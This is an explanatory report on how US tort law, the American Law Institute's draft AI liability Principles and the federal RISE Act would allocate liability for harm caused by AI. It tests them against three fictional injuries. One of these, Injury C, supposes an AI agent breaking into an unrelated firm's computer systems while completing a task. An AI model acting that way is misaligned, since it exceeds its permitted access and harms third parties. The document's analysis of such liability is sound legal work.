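# Two federal AI liability bills and the American Law Institute's common-law principles

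## How American law decides who pays for harm caused by AI

In the United States, liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is mainly a question of tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that lets an injured person recover money from whoever is legally responsible. Tort law has few rules specific to AI, so courts apply doctrines that earlier judges developed for car crashes, surgery and faulty machines. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Health* that lawsuits over health-related AI rest primarily on state statutes and state common law, which judges make case by case.

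Three texts, none of them in force, would change or clarify that position. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, announced one of them in October 2024 in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It is still drafting these Principles, which apply existing state tort law to AI.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (S. 2081) on June 12, 2025. It would shield AI developers (broadly, whoever designs, trains or substantially changes an AI system) from some lawsuits if they publish certain documents about their products.

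Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) on September 29, 2025. It would let injured people sue in federal court over defective AI.

All three take for granted two kinds of tort claim, negligence and strict products liability. A plaintiff (the person who sues) who wins either claim can recover compensatory damages, which may include money for pain and suffering. Courts add punitive damages only if the defendant behaved especially badly.

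### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the argument in court is about somebody's conduct. A plaintiff must ordinarily prove four things, which the Congressional Research Service set out in *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023):

- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. A driver owes pedestrians and other drivers reasonable care. A doctor generally owes patients something stricter, the standard of care and prudence that prevails in the medical community.
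- Breach: the defendant fell short of that duty, for instance by acting carelessly.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough to count, which lawyers call proximate cause. Typically a defendant answers only for injuries that they could reasonably have anticipated.
- Harm: the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognizes. Bodily injury and property damage ordinarily qualify. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over pure economic loss, such as lost revenue.

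Nobody can sue an AI system, so a negligence suit over AI has to find fault with people or companies. The retired judge Brian MacKenzie argues in *AI Tort Liability* (2025) that existing doctrine can do this. A developer may be careless in testing a system for known ways of failing or in warning about its limits. A hospital or bank may choose a system unfit for the task or fail to train staff in its weaknesses. A user may rely on the system for something that calls for professional judgment. If several of them were careless, courts can divide the responsibility among them. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's negligence on the job, so a hospital may have to pay for a doctor's mistake.

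The usual objection is that plaintiffs will fail to prove causation because nobody can fully explain why a modern AI system produced a given output. MacKenzie replies that courts have long handled complex causation in cases about chemical exposure and drug side effects, and that a plaintiff needs only evidence that the breach more likely than not caused the harm. This reply is stronger on causation than on breach. To show that a developer tested its system carelessly, a plaintiff has to learn what testing was done, and the developer holds those records. The plaintiff may not see them until after filing suit, when the court can order both sides to exchange evidence.

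### Strict products liability

Under strict products liability, a commercial seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product, no matter how careful the seller was. The plaintiff must show that the defendant sold the product and was in the business of selling such products, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts have given for this rule is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured customer.

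The rule owes much of its wording to the American Law Institute, which publishes Restatements: texts that set out as rules what courts have decided. A Restatement is persuasive, not binding, and each state's courts choose how far to follow it. The vast majority of states adopted the Institute's 1965 rule on defective products, according to *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter from CALI, a publisher of free law books. In 1998 the Institute brought out a successor, the products liability volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which sorts defects into three kinds:

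- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- A product is defective in design when a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer feasible design that the maker could have adopted, would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- A product is defective for want of adequate instructions or warnings when reasonable ones would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

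What a plaintiff must prove depends on the type of defect alleged, as a Texas case about a pickup truck shows. In June 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a Ford F-350 that he had bought three months earlier, and hit two parked cars in Austin. The rear axle had come away from the springs, though U-shaped bolts should have held them together. Ledesma said that this caused the crash, while Ford said that it resulted from the crash. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded Ledesma $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas sent the case back for a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect must be a departure from the maker's own specifications. Without that instruction, the court reasoned, the jurors might have held Ford liable for the truck's design without the proof of a safer alternative that Texas law requires for a design claim.

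Now suppose the truck was at fault. If one bolt left the factory weaker than Ford's drawings called for, the truck had a manufacturing defect, and Ford pays even if its inspections were excellent. If the bolt matched the drawings but the drawings specified one too weak for the load, the driver would claim a design defect and would usually have to show that a stronger fastening was feasible. If the bolts hold only when the owner tightens them after the first few thousand miles, and the manual leaves this out, the missing warning is the defect. A negligence claim would instead depend on what Ford's engineers and inspectors knew, what they checked, and what a careful company would have done. The two kinds of claim differ most clearly when a single weak bolt slips past a careful inspector, because the driver can then win in strict liability but loses in negligence.

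The gap between strict liability and negligence is much narrower when the complaint is about design or warnings. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that discusses new legal scholarship, describes the 1998 Restatement as keeping strict liability for manufacturing defects but applying a lower, "reasonably safe" standard to designs and warnings. Asking whether a maker should have adopted a safer feasible design is close to asking whether it took reasonable care. CALI notes that the requirement to show an alternative design is contested, and not every state imposes it. Some courts let a plaintiff win by showing that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

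Most AI claims are likely to allege defective design or inadequate warnings. Customers of a given AI model generally get copies of the same trained software, so a harmful answer seldom comes from a manufacturing defect in one copy. A plaintiff who must prove an alternative design then has to say what the developer should have built differently, which is hard for a system whose behavior comes from training rather than from a detailed engineering design.

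A plaintiff who claims strict products liability must first show that the AI is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have typically regarded software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will extend the doctrine to the language models behind chatbots. In *Raine*, a suit against the maker of ChatGPT, the plaintiffs argue that the chatbot was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

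One court has partly agreed with them. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, the judge allowed a products liability claim against the developer to proceed. According to *AI as a Product*, from the UIC Law Library at the University of Illinois Chicago, the court held that the app could count as a product, and the claims concerned defects in its design, not the content of its speech. The ruling did not find the developer liable, and it does not bind other trial courts.

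### What Congress can change

Tort law is mostly state law, so the same injury can lead to different results in Texas and California. Congress can override those differences if it acts under one of its constitutional powers, such as the power over interstate commerce. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law then displaces conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. A statute may preempt state law expressly. Courts may also infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Preemption* (2019).

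Congress can change tort law in several ways, and it can combine them. It can add a federal claim, letting an injured person sue under federal law as well as state law. It can remove state claims, either across a whole field or only for certain defendants and situations. Or it can set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states set stricter pollution standards than the federal one but not weaker ones. A ceiling, by contrast, is a limit that state law may not exceed. Congress usually creates a floor by adding a savings clause, which preserves stricter state laws, according to a 2022 Duke University summary of preemption clauses.

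The RISE Act would remove certain state claims against developers, while the AI LEAD Act would add a federal claim and set a floor. The difference matters most to people injured in states whose law is already generous. A floor leaves their state claims in place, but a statute that removes those claims may leave them with nothing unless it provides something in exchange.

Both bills will expire if they do not become law before the current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, the date given in Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress*. Bills do not carry over from one two-year Congress to the next, as the Library of Congress explains in *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020). Even a bill that has cleared its committee expires unless a member reintroduces it, as Senator Bingaman's office told constituents in *What happens to bills the Senate has not addressed* (2010).

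Only a sitting member can do that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2020). Both lead sponsors are retiring, Lummis after one term and Durbin after five. On November 3, 2026, Harriet Hageman, a Republican, won Lummis's Wyoming seat, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Harriet Hageman wins election to U.S. Senate from Wyoming*, and Juliana Stratton, a Democrat, won Durbin's Illinois seat, according to PBS News' *Juliana Stratton makes history with Black women in the Senate*.

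POPVOX's *What happens to bills after Congress adjourns?* calls bills in this position "orphans", though a departing sponsor sometimes hands a bill to a colleague. Hawley, whose term runs until January 2031, is an obvious candidate to take over the AI LEAD Act, but he may prefer a different bill. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, he called for new AI regulation, and he is planning a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*. Lummis introduced the RISE Act alone, so it will return only if another senator adopts it.

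### Three injuries

Three fictional injuries, A, B and C, allow a comparison of the Principles and the two bills on the same facts.

In Injury A, a hospital doctor examines a patient with a severe headache and runs a brain scan through an AI tool that a developer sells for reading such scans. The scan shows a bleed, but the tool misses it. The doctor relies on the result and sends the patient home, where the patient dies.

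In injury B, a sixteen-year-old boy talks with a chatbot on his phone for months and then kills himself. No doctor, counselor or other professional takes part in the conversations.

Injury C involves an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision. A developer built the agent, and another company runs it for its own business. While working on a task, the agent breaks into the computer systems of a small firm that has no contract with either company. The firm has to stop trading for several days and loses money. The break-in injures nobody and damages nothing physical.

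## The American Law Institute's draft principles

The Principles would change the law the least of the three texts, because they leave state tort law in place. The American Law Institute cannot make law, so the Principles' effect will depend on whether judges find the reasoning sound.

Judges have often followed the Institute. Section 402A, the Institute's 1965 rule on defective products, gave rise to modern strict products liability, according to Mark Geistfeld, the New York University professor who leads the drafting of the Principles. The section ran to about 14 pages, but by the 1990s courts had decided so many cases under it that the Institute needed more than 300 pages to restate the subject. State supreme courts still adopt the Institute's rules. In 2026 New Jersey's supreme court adopted a Restatement test for when a lawyer owes a duty to someone who is not a client, according to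 the Institute's newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026).

Only members and project participants can read the drafts. The fullest public account is Geistfeld's May 2026 interview on a law firm's podcast, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. The details about the drafts below come from that interview unless another source is named.

The project grew out of a conference held in Palo Alto after ChatGPT appeared. The hosts, Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, worried that AI companies thought they had no legal responsibility for safety until Congress acted. Geistfeld and other tort scholars told the companies that they were already liable under tort law. Some people from the industry replied that they would welcome clearer rules, and Geistfeld wrote the proposal with some of them and with Carnegie.

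The American Law Institute could not write a Restatement because courts had decided too few AI cases to restate. Principles usually address legislatures, agencies or private bodies, but they can address courts "when an area is so new that there is little established law," according to the Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The AI principles will look like a Restatement, with short rules followed by comments and notes. The notes will contain arguments from older doctrine, since there are few AI rulings to cite.

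Geistfeld says that the reporters, as the Institute calls its drafters, are working out what existing law requires, not proposing what it should be. A court would have no reason to defer to such proposals, and he doubts that the Institute's members would approve them. But existing law does not always give one answer. For example, to decide whether AI is a product, the reporters have to choose between lines of reasoning that earlier judges never had to compare.

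### Scope and current stage

The Principles cover physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage. The page *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* on the Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, explains that copyright infringement, defamation and privacy raise distinct questions and belong to separate Restatement projects. The Institute may consider a broader approach later.

Geistfeld and his associate reporter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, must take each part of the text through several rounds of review, which the American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle* sets out:

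1. The reporters write a Preliminary Draft. The project's advisers comment on it, as does a consultative group that any member of the Institute may join.
2. When the Institute's director thinks the material is ready, the reporters revise it into a Council Draft. The Council, the Institute's governing board, can send it back or pass it on.
3. The members debate a Tentative Draft at their annual meeting and vote on it. Whatever they reject returns to the reporters.

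A text becomes the Institute's position only after its Council and members both approve it. The Principles are still at the first step of that process. On June 26, 2026, the advisers met to discuss Preliminary Draft No. 2, which contains five sections of an opening chapter and three sections on the difference between products and services. According to the American Law Institute, the opening chapter is almost entirely new and deals with AI models and systems, whereas the earlier version dealt with computer algorithms. The Institute scheduled another meeting for October 30.

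The American Law Institute's members did not vote on any AI draft at their May 2026 meeting and do not meet again until May 2027, so no part of the Principles can become the Institute's position before then. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade." He also expects courts to cite preliminary drafts long before the project is finished, although the Institute asks people not to cite them.

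### Who advises the reporters

Geistfeld says the American Law Institute's project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, has about 60 advisers, including the general counsel of leading AI companies. The participants listed on the project's page include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Apple and Salesforce, as well as federal and state judges, law professors and lawyers who represent injured people.

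Companies that may be sued under these rules can therefore comment on drafts that the public cannot read. However, the Council and the members make the decisions, and the advisers only give advice. Geistfeld calls the group highly representative and says that a one-sided text would have less influence.

Critics of the Institute as a whole have accused it of favoring plaintiffs. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit civil lawsuits, argues that the Institute has moved from scholarship to advocacy. The association's *From Legal Scholarship to Legal Advocacy* quotes the late Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint that the Restatements' authors had "abandoned the mission of describing the law."

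Many participants lost confidence in another Institute project, the Copyright Restatement, and resigned from it. Senators asked in a *Letter to ALI on Copyright Restatement Project* (2026) whether resignations on that scale were typical.

### Reasonable care, layer by layer

The first principle is that the common law of torts applies to AI models and systems. The next is that anyone who distributes, provides or releases one must use reasonable care. The reporters are concentrating on commercial providers and have left users' liability for a second round of work.

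Several companies may have contributed to one AI product, so the reporters tie each company's duties to what it controls:

- The developer of the base model, the general model on which other companies build, chooses the original training data. Companies that build on the model cannot change that choice, so responsibility for unrepresentative data rests mainly with the developer.
- A company that fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it further for a particular use such as legal work, answers for the data it adds.
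- A company that runs the finished system can watch how people use it, so the duty to monitor falls there. A developer that only builds the base model may have no way to do this.

One company can occupy all three layers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and would then owe all three duties.

Reasonable care depends on what a company could foresee. It only has to foresee the general kind of risk, not a particular output. In Geistfeld's example, a diagnostic model trained only on white men will foreseeably be worse at finding tumors in other people. A chatbot provider can likewise foresee that someone will ask how to build a bioweapon, so a careful provider adds a filter. Geistfeld accepts that some AI behavior will surprise everyone, and notes that some human behavior does too.

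State disclosure laws could make the standard more precise. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (not the federal RISE Act) require large developers to publish their safety measures. Without such laws, a company's practices usually become public only through litigation. Geistfeld hopes courts can incorporate the disclosed measures into the liability rules, so that companies compete to be safer.

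### Opacity and causation

Geistfeld thinks many people overstate the difficulty of applying negligence law to AI when nobody can see why a model did what it did. If an AI agent replaces a human employee in dealing with customers online, a court could hold it to the standard of a reasonably careful person and judge only its behavior. Courts already treat people this way, since no judge can see what a driver was thinking. Geistfeld offers this as a plausible starting point. It suits agents that do human jobs but helps less with systems that do things no person does, because the court then has no careful person to compare them with.

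Geistfeld suspects that courts will need "targeted rules of strict liability" when the inner workings matter and the plaintiff cannot prove fault. He has not said publicly which cases those would be.

He is less confident about causation, which the reporters had not studied closely by May. AI models work with probabilities, and the nearest precedents are cases about drugs, toxic chemicals and late diagnoses. MacKenzie finds such cases reassuring, but Geistfeld points out that courts have found them difficult to decide.

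Suppose, for example, that a scan-reading tool misses 5 bleeds in every 100, and that proper testing would have cut this to 3. The developer's carelessness then accounts for 2 of every 5 misses. But for any one patient whose bleed the tool missed, there is a 60% chance that a properly tested tool would have missed it too. No patient can show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, so they all lose their cases.

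Geistfeld argues that a developer in effect owes no duty if nobody can ever prove causation. Injured people would then have a right without a remedy, which several state constitutions may not allow. But he is also unwilling to excuse plaintiffs from proving causation just because it is hard. He expects this issue to be among the most contentious parts of the project.

### Product or service?

Plaintiffs physically harmed by AI usually claim both negligence and strict products liability. The strict liability claim fails if the court decides that the AI is a service rather than a product.

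For decades courts had no need to define the difference, because a product was something a person could pick up. New York's highest court noted only a few years ago that it had never defined "product." The 1998 Restatement left the question of software to later cases. According to Geistfeld, touch mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into a physical object. A court can judge a ladder's safety by examining it, without asking how the maker behaved, but to judge a lawyer's advice it has to ask how carefully the lawyer worked.

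Lawsuits over social media produced one way to extend the idea to software. Thousands of these suits allege that platforms addicted young users, according to Fathom, an AI policy group. Early rulings treated complaints about what posts said as concerning a service, but found that complaints about how a platform delivered them could concern a product. By May 2026, some cases had ended in what newspapers described as products liability verdicts over defective algorithms.

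The distinction works reasonably well for a platform that delivers other people's posts, but it fails for a chatbot, because everything a chatbot produces is information. Treating all information as a service would mean that no chatbot could ever be a product, while treating it all as a product would put a system that writes short stories under the same rules as one that reads brain scans.

In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, also known as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge let a products liability claim over the app's design proceed. Fathom reports that the judge also allowed a negligence claim, based on the allegation that the developers knew the risks when they released the chatbot. The plaintiff could pursue both theories at that early stage, so the case did not settle the matter.

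The reporters' first answer got a lukewarm response. They revised it for the June meeting, and Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that he was fairly comfortable with the new version. The American Law Institute has not published the revised version but says that it does not define a defect.

Geistfeld has since published his own theory, which is not the Institute's position. Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026) reprints the abstract. He argues that a court can judge the output without examining the provider's conduct when the provider has implicitly promised either that a statement of fact is true or that the system will perform reasonably safely. A companion chatbot marketed to teenagers carries an implied promise that talking to it is reasonably safe, so its outputs function like a product. AI-written fiction functions like a service because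 it carries no promise of truth.

This explains the easy cases well, but it is harder to apply to an answer that mixes fact with judgment, as much medical and financial advice does. It is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because its maker may not have promised teenagers anything specific.

Legislatures could settle the question themselves. The European Union's product liability directive classifies software as a product. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state law that would make the most advanced AI models products and would usually treat their developers as the manufacturers. However, fear of products liability may lead companies to record less, because a company that investigates an accident and writes down the cause creates evidence for the next plaintiff, according to the abstract in Legal Theory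 Blog's *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026).

### The case for broad strict liability

Many tort scholars would go further than Geistfeld's targeted rules. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article that The ALI Adviser summarizes, sets out their argument to answer it. These scholars argue that if AI is too opaque for plaintiffs to prove negligence or a defect, commercial distributors should pay for all the injuries it causes. Bearing the full cost would give companies a reason to make their systems safer, and their liability insurance would compensate the victims.

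The article replies that the argument ignores the price of insurance. Paying injured people through liability insurance is expensive, and broader liability would add substantially to that expense. A liability insurer typically pays for lawyers and for pain and suffering, which ordinary health insurance does not cover, and companies can pass the cost on to customers. This is a good reason to be wary of liability for every injury. It is a weaker objection to strict liability limited to cases where proof is impossible, and it does little for victims whose losses no other insurance covers.

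The ALI Adviser also carries summaries of two articles that draw on older doctrine. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for holding developers of base models liable. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* returns to section 402A and its consumer-expectations test. It contends that the 1998 Restatement in effect discarded that test by defining a malfunction as a departure from the maker's intended design. A trained model can fail badly without departing from any design. Under a consumer-expectations test, a plaintiff could rely on the failure itself and would not have to propose a better model. Articles on the site do not necessarily represent the Institute's position.

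### Injuries A, B and C

The Principles cover the patient's death in Injury A because it is a bodily injury. The developer of the scan-reading tool owed reasonable care in choosing its training scans and testing the result. If another company supplied the base model, that company is responsible for the data it chose. The family's main difficulty would be proving causation, since they may have to show both that a careful developer's tool would have caught the bleed and that treatment would then have saved the patient.

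They may also have a products liability claim. Under Geistfeld's theory, a report that a scan shows no bleed looks like a product because it is either true or false. The developer would argue that reading scans takes judgment. The second round will address the liability of the doctor and the hospital as users of the tool, but ordinary malpractice law already applies to both.

Injury B is also within the scope. The boy's parents could claim negligence no matter how a court classifies the chatbot. The company that ran it could have monitored months of conversations, and a court would ask whether a careful company would have noticed the danger and acted. The products claim depends more on marketing. It is strong if the company sold the chatbot as a companion for teenagers, and uncertain if it offered a general assistant that a teenager happened to use. In either case, the company will probably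 argue that the boy would have killed himself anyway.

The Principles as they stand do not cover the small firm's loss in Injury C, because it lost only money. They would have covered the property damage if the agent had wrecked the firm's computers. The firm can still sue under existing state law, but courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do. A judge could also use Geistfeld's comparison with a careful human, which would favor the firm because a careful employee does not break into a stranger's computers to finish a task.

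## The RISE Act: immunity in exchange for disclosure

The RISE Act (the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*) would remove some existing claims against AI developers, all of which the Principles leave in place. A developer that publishes certain documents about its AI product would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the public would get information about the product, but no new right to sue and no compensation fund.

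### Who is immune, and for what

The bill defines a developer broadly, to include anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or markets it under their own name. A hospital that retrains a scan-reading tool on its own scans could be a developer, and so could a company that puts its brand on somebody else's model. Each would apparently have to meet the bill's conditions itself.

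The immunity applies only when a learned professional uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is a licensed individual with specialized training who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment when using tools. But the immunity also covers lawsuits by people who are not clients. If an engineer uses AI to design a bridge and the bridge falls on a passing driver, the driver cannot sue the developer. An engineer who has to pay the driver probably cannot recover a share from the developer.

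The bill expressly preempts state-law claims in these cases. It grants immunity from "civil liability" in general, so it would also conflict with the AI LEAD Act's federal claim if both bills passed.

The developer is immune only for an "error," which can be either of two things:

- A false output: an answer, action, piece of advice or significant omission that is untrue, invented, misleading or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm."
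- A failed task: a failure to do something that the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to do.

Oddly, the definition of a false output, read literally, protects developers from liability for harm they could have foreseen, but not for harm that nobody could have foreseen. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer argues that the harm was unforeseeable. To keep its immunity under the Act, it would have to argue that the harm was foreseeable, without admitting that it knew of the risk and ignored it.

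This matters less than it appears, because a plaintiff who insists that the harm was unforeseeable has usually lost the negligence case anyway. Most failures of professional tools would also count as failed tasks, for which foreseeability is irrelevant. The developer most at risk is one whose general-purpose chatbot gives a surprising false answer on a subject the developer never claimed it could handle, in a state where strict products liability does not depend on foreseeability. A court could also avoid the problem by reading the foreseeability phrase as qualifying only "incomplete," the word just before it.

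### What the developer must publish

The developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deploying the product, and then keep both up to date. It must also give professionals separate documentation.

- The model card describes the sources of the training data, how the developer evaluated the product, how well it performed, its intended uses and limits, and the safeguards against errors.
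- The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first question), any other hidden text or images it receives, any "constitution" of principles used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers.
- The documentation for professionals must describe, clearly and conspicuously, the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

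Some developers already publish part of this. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution as examples of documents that describe the principles a model learns to follow. The bill would also require developers to disclose hidden prompts and instructions to raters.

A developer may redact the model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to the product's safety, and must justify each redaction in writing at the time. The bill gives no similar permission to redact the model card.

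Disclosure is voluntary, and a developer that publishes nothing faces no penalty but remains liable under existing law. To qualify for immunity, a developer's model card must be at least as rigorous as those of its "industry peers," so a thin one may be enough if they all disclose little. No agency checks the documents, so a court would be the first to examine them, after somebody was hurt.

The conditions also concern disclosure rather than safety, so a developer that honestly reports a high error rate can qualify for immunity as easily as one that reports a low rate.

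### When the immunity fails

A developer is not immune if it committed willful misconduct or acted recklessly, which roughly means that it consciously ignored a serious risk. It keeps its immunity if it was only careless. The bill also preserves state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside a professional's use of the product.

Developers have 30 days to update their documents after they deploy a new version or discover a new and material way the product fails. A developer that misses this deadline loses its immunity only if the missing update causes harm after the deadline. VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) reports that missing the deadline is enough to lose immunity, which is stricter than the bill's text.

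Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its scan-reading tool misses small bleeds in patients who take blood thinners. It has until March 31 to update its documents. If the flaw harms a patient on March 20, the developer is still immune unless its conduct was reckless. If the developer has still not published an update by April 10, and the flaw then harms a patient whom a warning would have protected, it loses its immunity. If a different flaw causes the harm, the developer remains immune because the missing update made no difference.

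It is unclear whether a developer that loses its immunity this way loses it for one patient's claim or for every claim about the product. The 30 days also start when the developer discovers a flaw, which gives developers a reason not to search thoroughly for them.

### Lummis's argument and the uncompensated client

Lummis argues that professionals can judge a tool for themselves once they know what it can and cannot do. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. Lummis denies that the bill gives AI "blanket immunity" and says professionals would remain "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make."

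Courts already reason in a similar way about prescription drugs. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) discusses in relation to AI, drug makers have to warn doctors rather than patients, because doctors can evaluate the risks and know the patient. But that doctrine covers only the duty to warn, so a drug maker that has warned doctors can still be liable for a contaminated batch. The RISE Act would go further and protect even a developer that had trained or tested its product carelessly.

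The argument is weakest when the professional did nothing wrong. Doctors are generally liable only for carelessness, and the bill does not make them liable for a tool's mistakes. If a competent doctor would also have trusted the tool, the doctor is not liable and the developer is immune, so the injured patient cannot recover damages from either. Existing law at least allows the patient to sue the developer.

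Better disclosure would reduce the number of such patients. Once a developer discloses that its tool is unreliable for people on blood thinners, a doctor who ignores the warning is careless, and the patient can sue the doctor. But a doctor who knows that a tool misses 5 in every 100 bleeds still can't tell which ones it missed, and checking every scan again would remove much of the reason for buying the tool. Developers also cannot disclose flaws they have not found.

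Lummis's best reply may be that professionals would become more demanding customers, because they would bear the cost of their own mistakes and could compare published error rates before choosing a tool. That gives developers some reason to improve, but less than if they also had to pay for the injuries.

### Support, criticism and current status

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, advised Lummis's office on the draft and tentatively endorsed the bill, as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* also reports. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, welcomed the push for transparency but had three reservations.

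Kokotajlo's first concern is that a company can accept liability and keep its specification secret, which limits how much transparency the bill adds where the risks are greatest. This is a serious weakness because immunity benefits only developers whose customers include professionals. The maker of a companion chatbot would gain nothing under the bill by publishing its specification.

He also worries that 30 days could be too long in a crisis. A developer must publish the documents for a new product before deploying it, so the delay affects only updates. But a developer could release a much more capable model as a new version of an old product and publish nothing about the changes for a month.

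Finally, companies might redact too much and call it intellectual property. Kokotajlo suggests making them explain why each redaction serves the public interest. The bill's test is easier to pass, since the developer only has to explain why the material is a trade secret. The ban on redacting safety information helps, but the developer first decides what is relevant to safety.

The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Lummis introduced it. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* showed it still in committee without a vote. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* lists no companion bill in the House.

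By contrast, a House Democrat has circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

The RISE Act's stated effective date, December 1, 2025, has already passed. If Congress enacted the text unchanged, it would cover conduct since that date. Few developers could benefit from the retroactive coverage, because they would need to have published the required documents before deployment.

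### Disclosure as evidence or as a condition of immunity

Under the Principles' duty of reasonable care, a court would weigh a developer's disclosures as evidence. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing fault in AI systems, argues that a developer's safeguards, training constraints and arrangements for human oversight help show whether it took reasonable care. It also argues that a prudent developer must act on warning signs from its own systems.

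Suppose a model card states that a tool misses twice as many bleeds in patients over 80. In a negligence suit, the family of an 83-year-old could use the card to show that the developer knew about the flaw and released the tool anyway. The developer could also use it to show that it had warned doctors, and a jury would decide whether the warning was enough. Under the RISE Act, the card helps the developer qualify for immunity. The jury would not consider whether a careful developer would have fixed the flaw, although the family could still try to prove recklessness.

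*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a 2026 article on AI misdiagnosis, proposes a middle course. Courts would presume that a medical AI product is not defective if, before deployment, its developer met eight standards, including technical safeguards and public disclosure. An injured patient could still win by proving that the product was defective.

State disclosure laws are compatible with the common-law approach. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires certain developers of frontier (most advanced) models to publish a safety framework and to post a report before releasing a new model. They must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to a state emergency office and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

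New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. It now closely tracks California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Large developers will have to follow the frameworks they publish, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026).

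Geistfeld hopes courts will use these disclosures when they decide what reasonable care requires. He told Consumer Finance Monitor that the best system combines tort law with regulation, though tort law has to give way when the two conflict.

The RISE Act would leave the state disclosure duties in place, but it would create a conflict over the purpose of disclosure. If a professional's use of a product led to an injury and the developer was immune, a court could no longer use the developer's disclosures to decide whether it had been careless. The state laws apply only to frontier developers, however, so a small company that makes a scan-reading tool may not have to publish anything under them, and the RISE Act would give it a reason to do so.

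### Injuries A, B and C

The RISE Act would change the result only in Injury A. The doctor is a learned professional, the patient is a client, and a tool sold for reading brain scans failed to read one correctly. If the developer met the Act's conditions, it would be immune from both the negligence and products liability claims. The difficult question of causation would not arise in a suit against the developer.

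To get around the immunity, the family could search the developer's documents for gaps or try to show that the developer had known about the flaw for more than 30 days. If another company supplied the base model and published nothing, that company may not be immune. The family could also argue that the doctor accepted the tool's result without using independent judgment, and so was not a learned professional under the bill. But this argument works best when the doctor was careless, and in that case the family can already sue for malpractice. If the doctor was careful, the family's remaining option is to show that the hospital chose the tool badly or failed to train its staff.

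No professional was involved in Injury B, so the boy's parents keep whatever claims state law gives them. The result might be different if a licensed counselor had used the chatbot to treat him.

The bill does not affect Injury C either. The company was running the agent for its own business, not as a professional serving a client, so the small firm has only existing state law, under which courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

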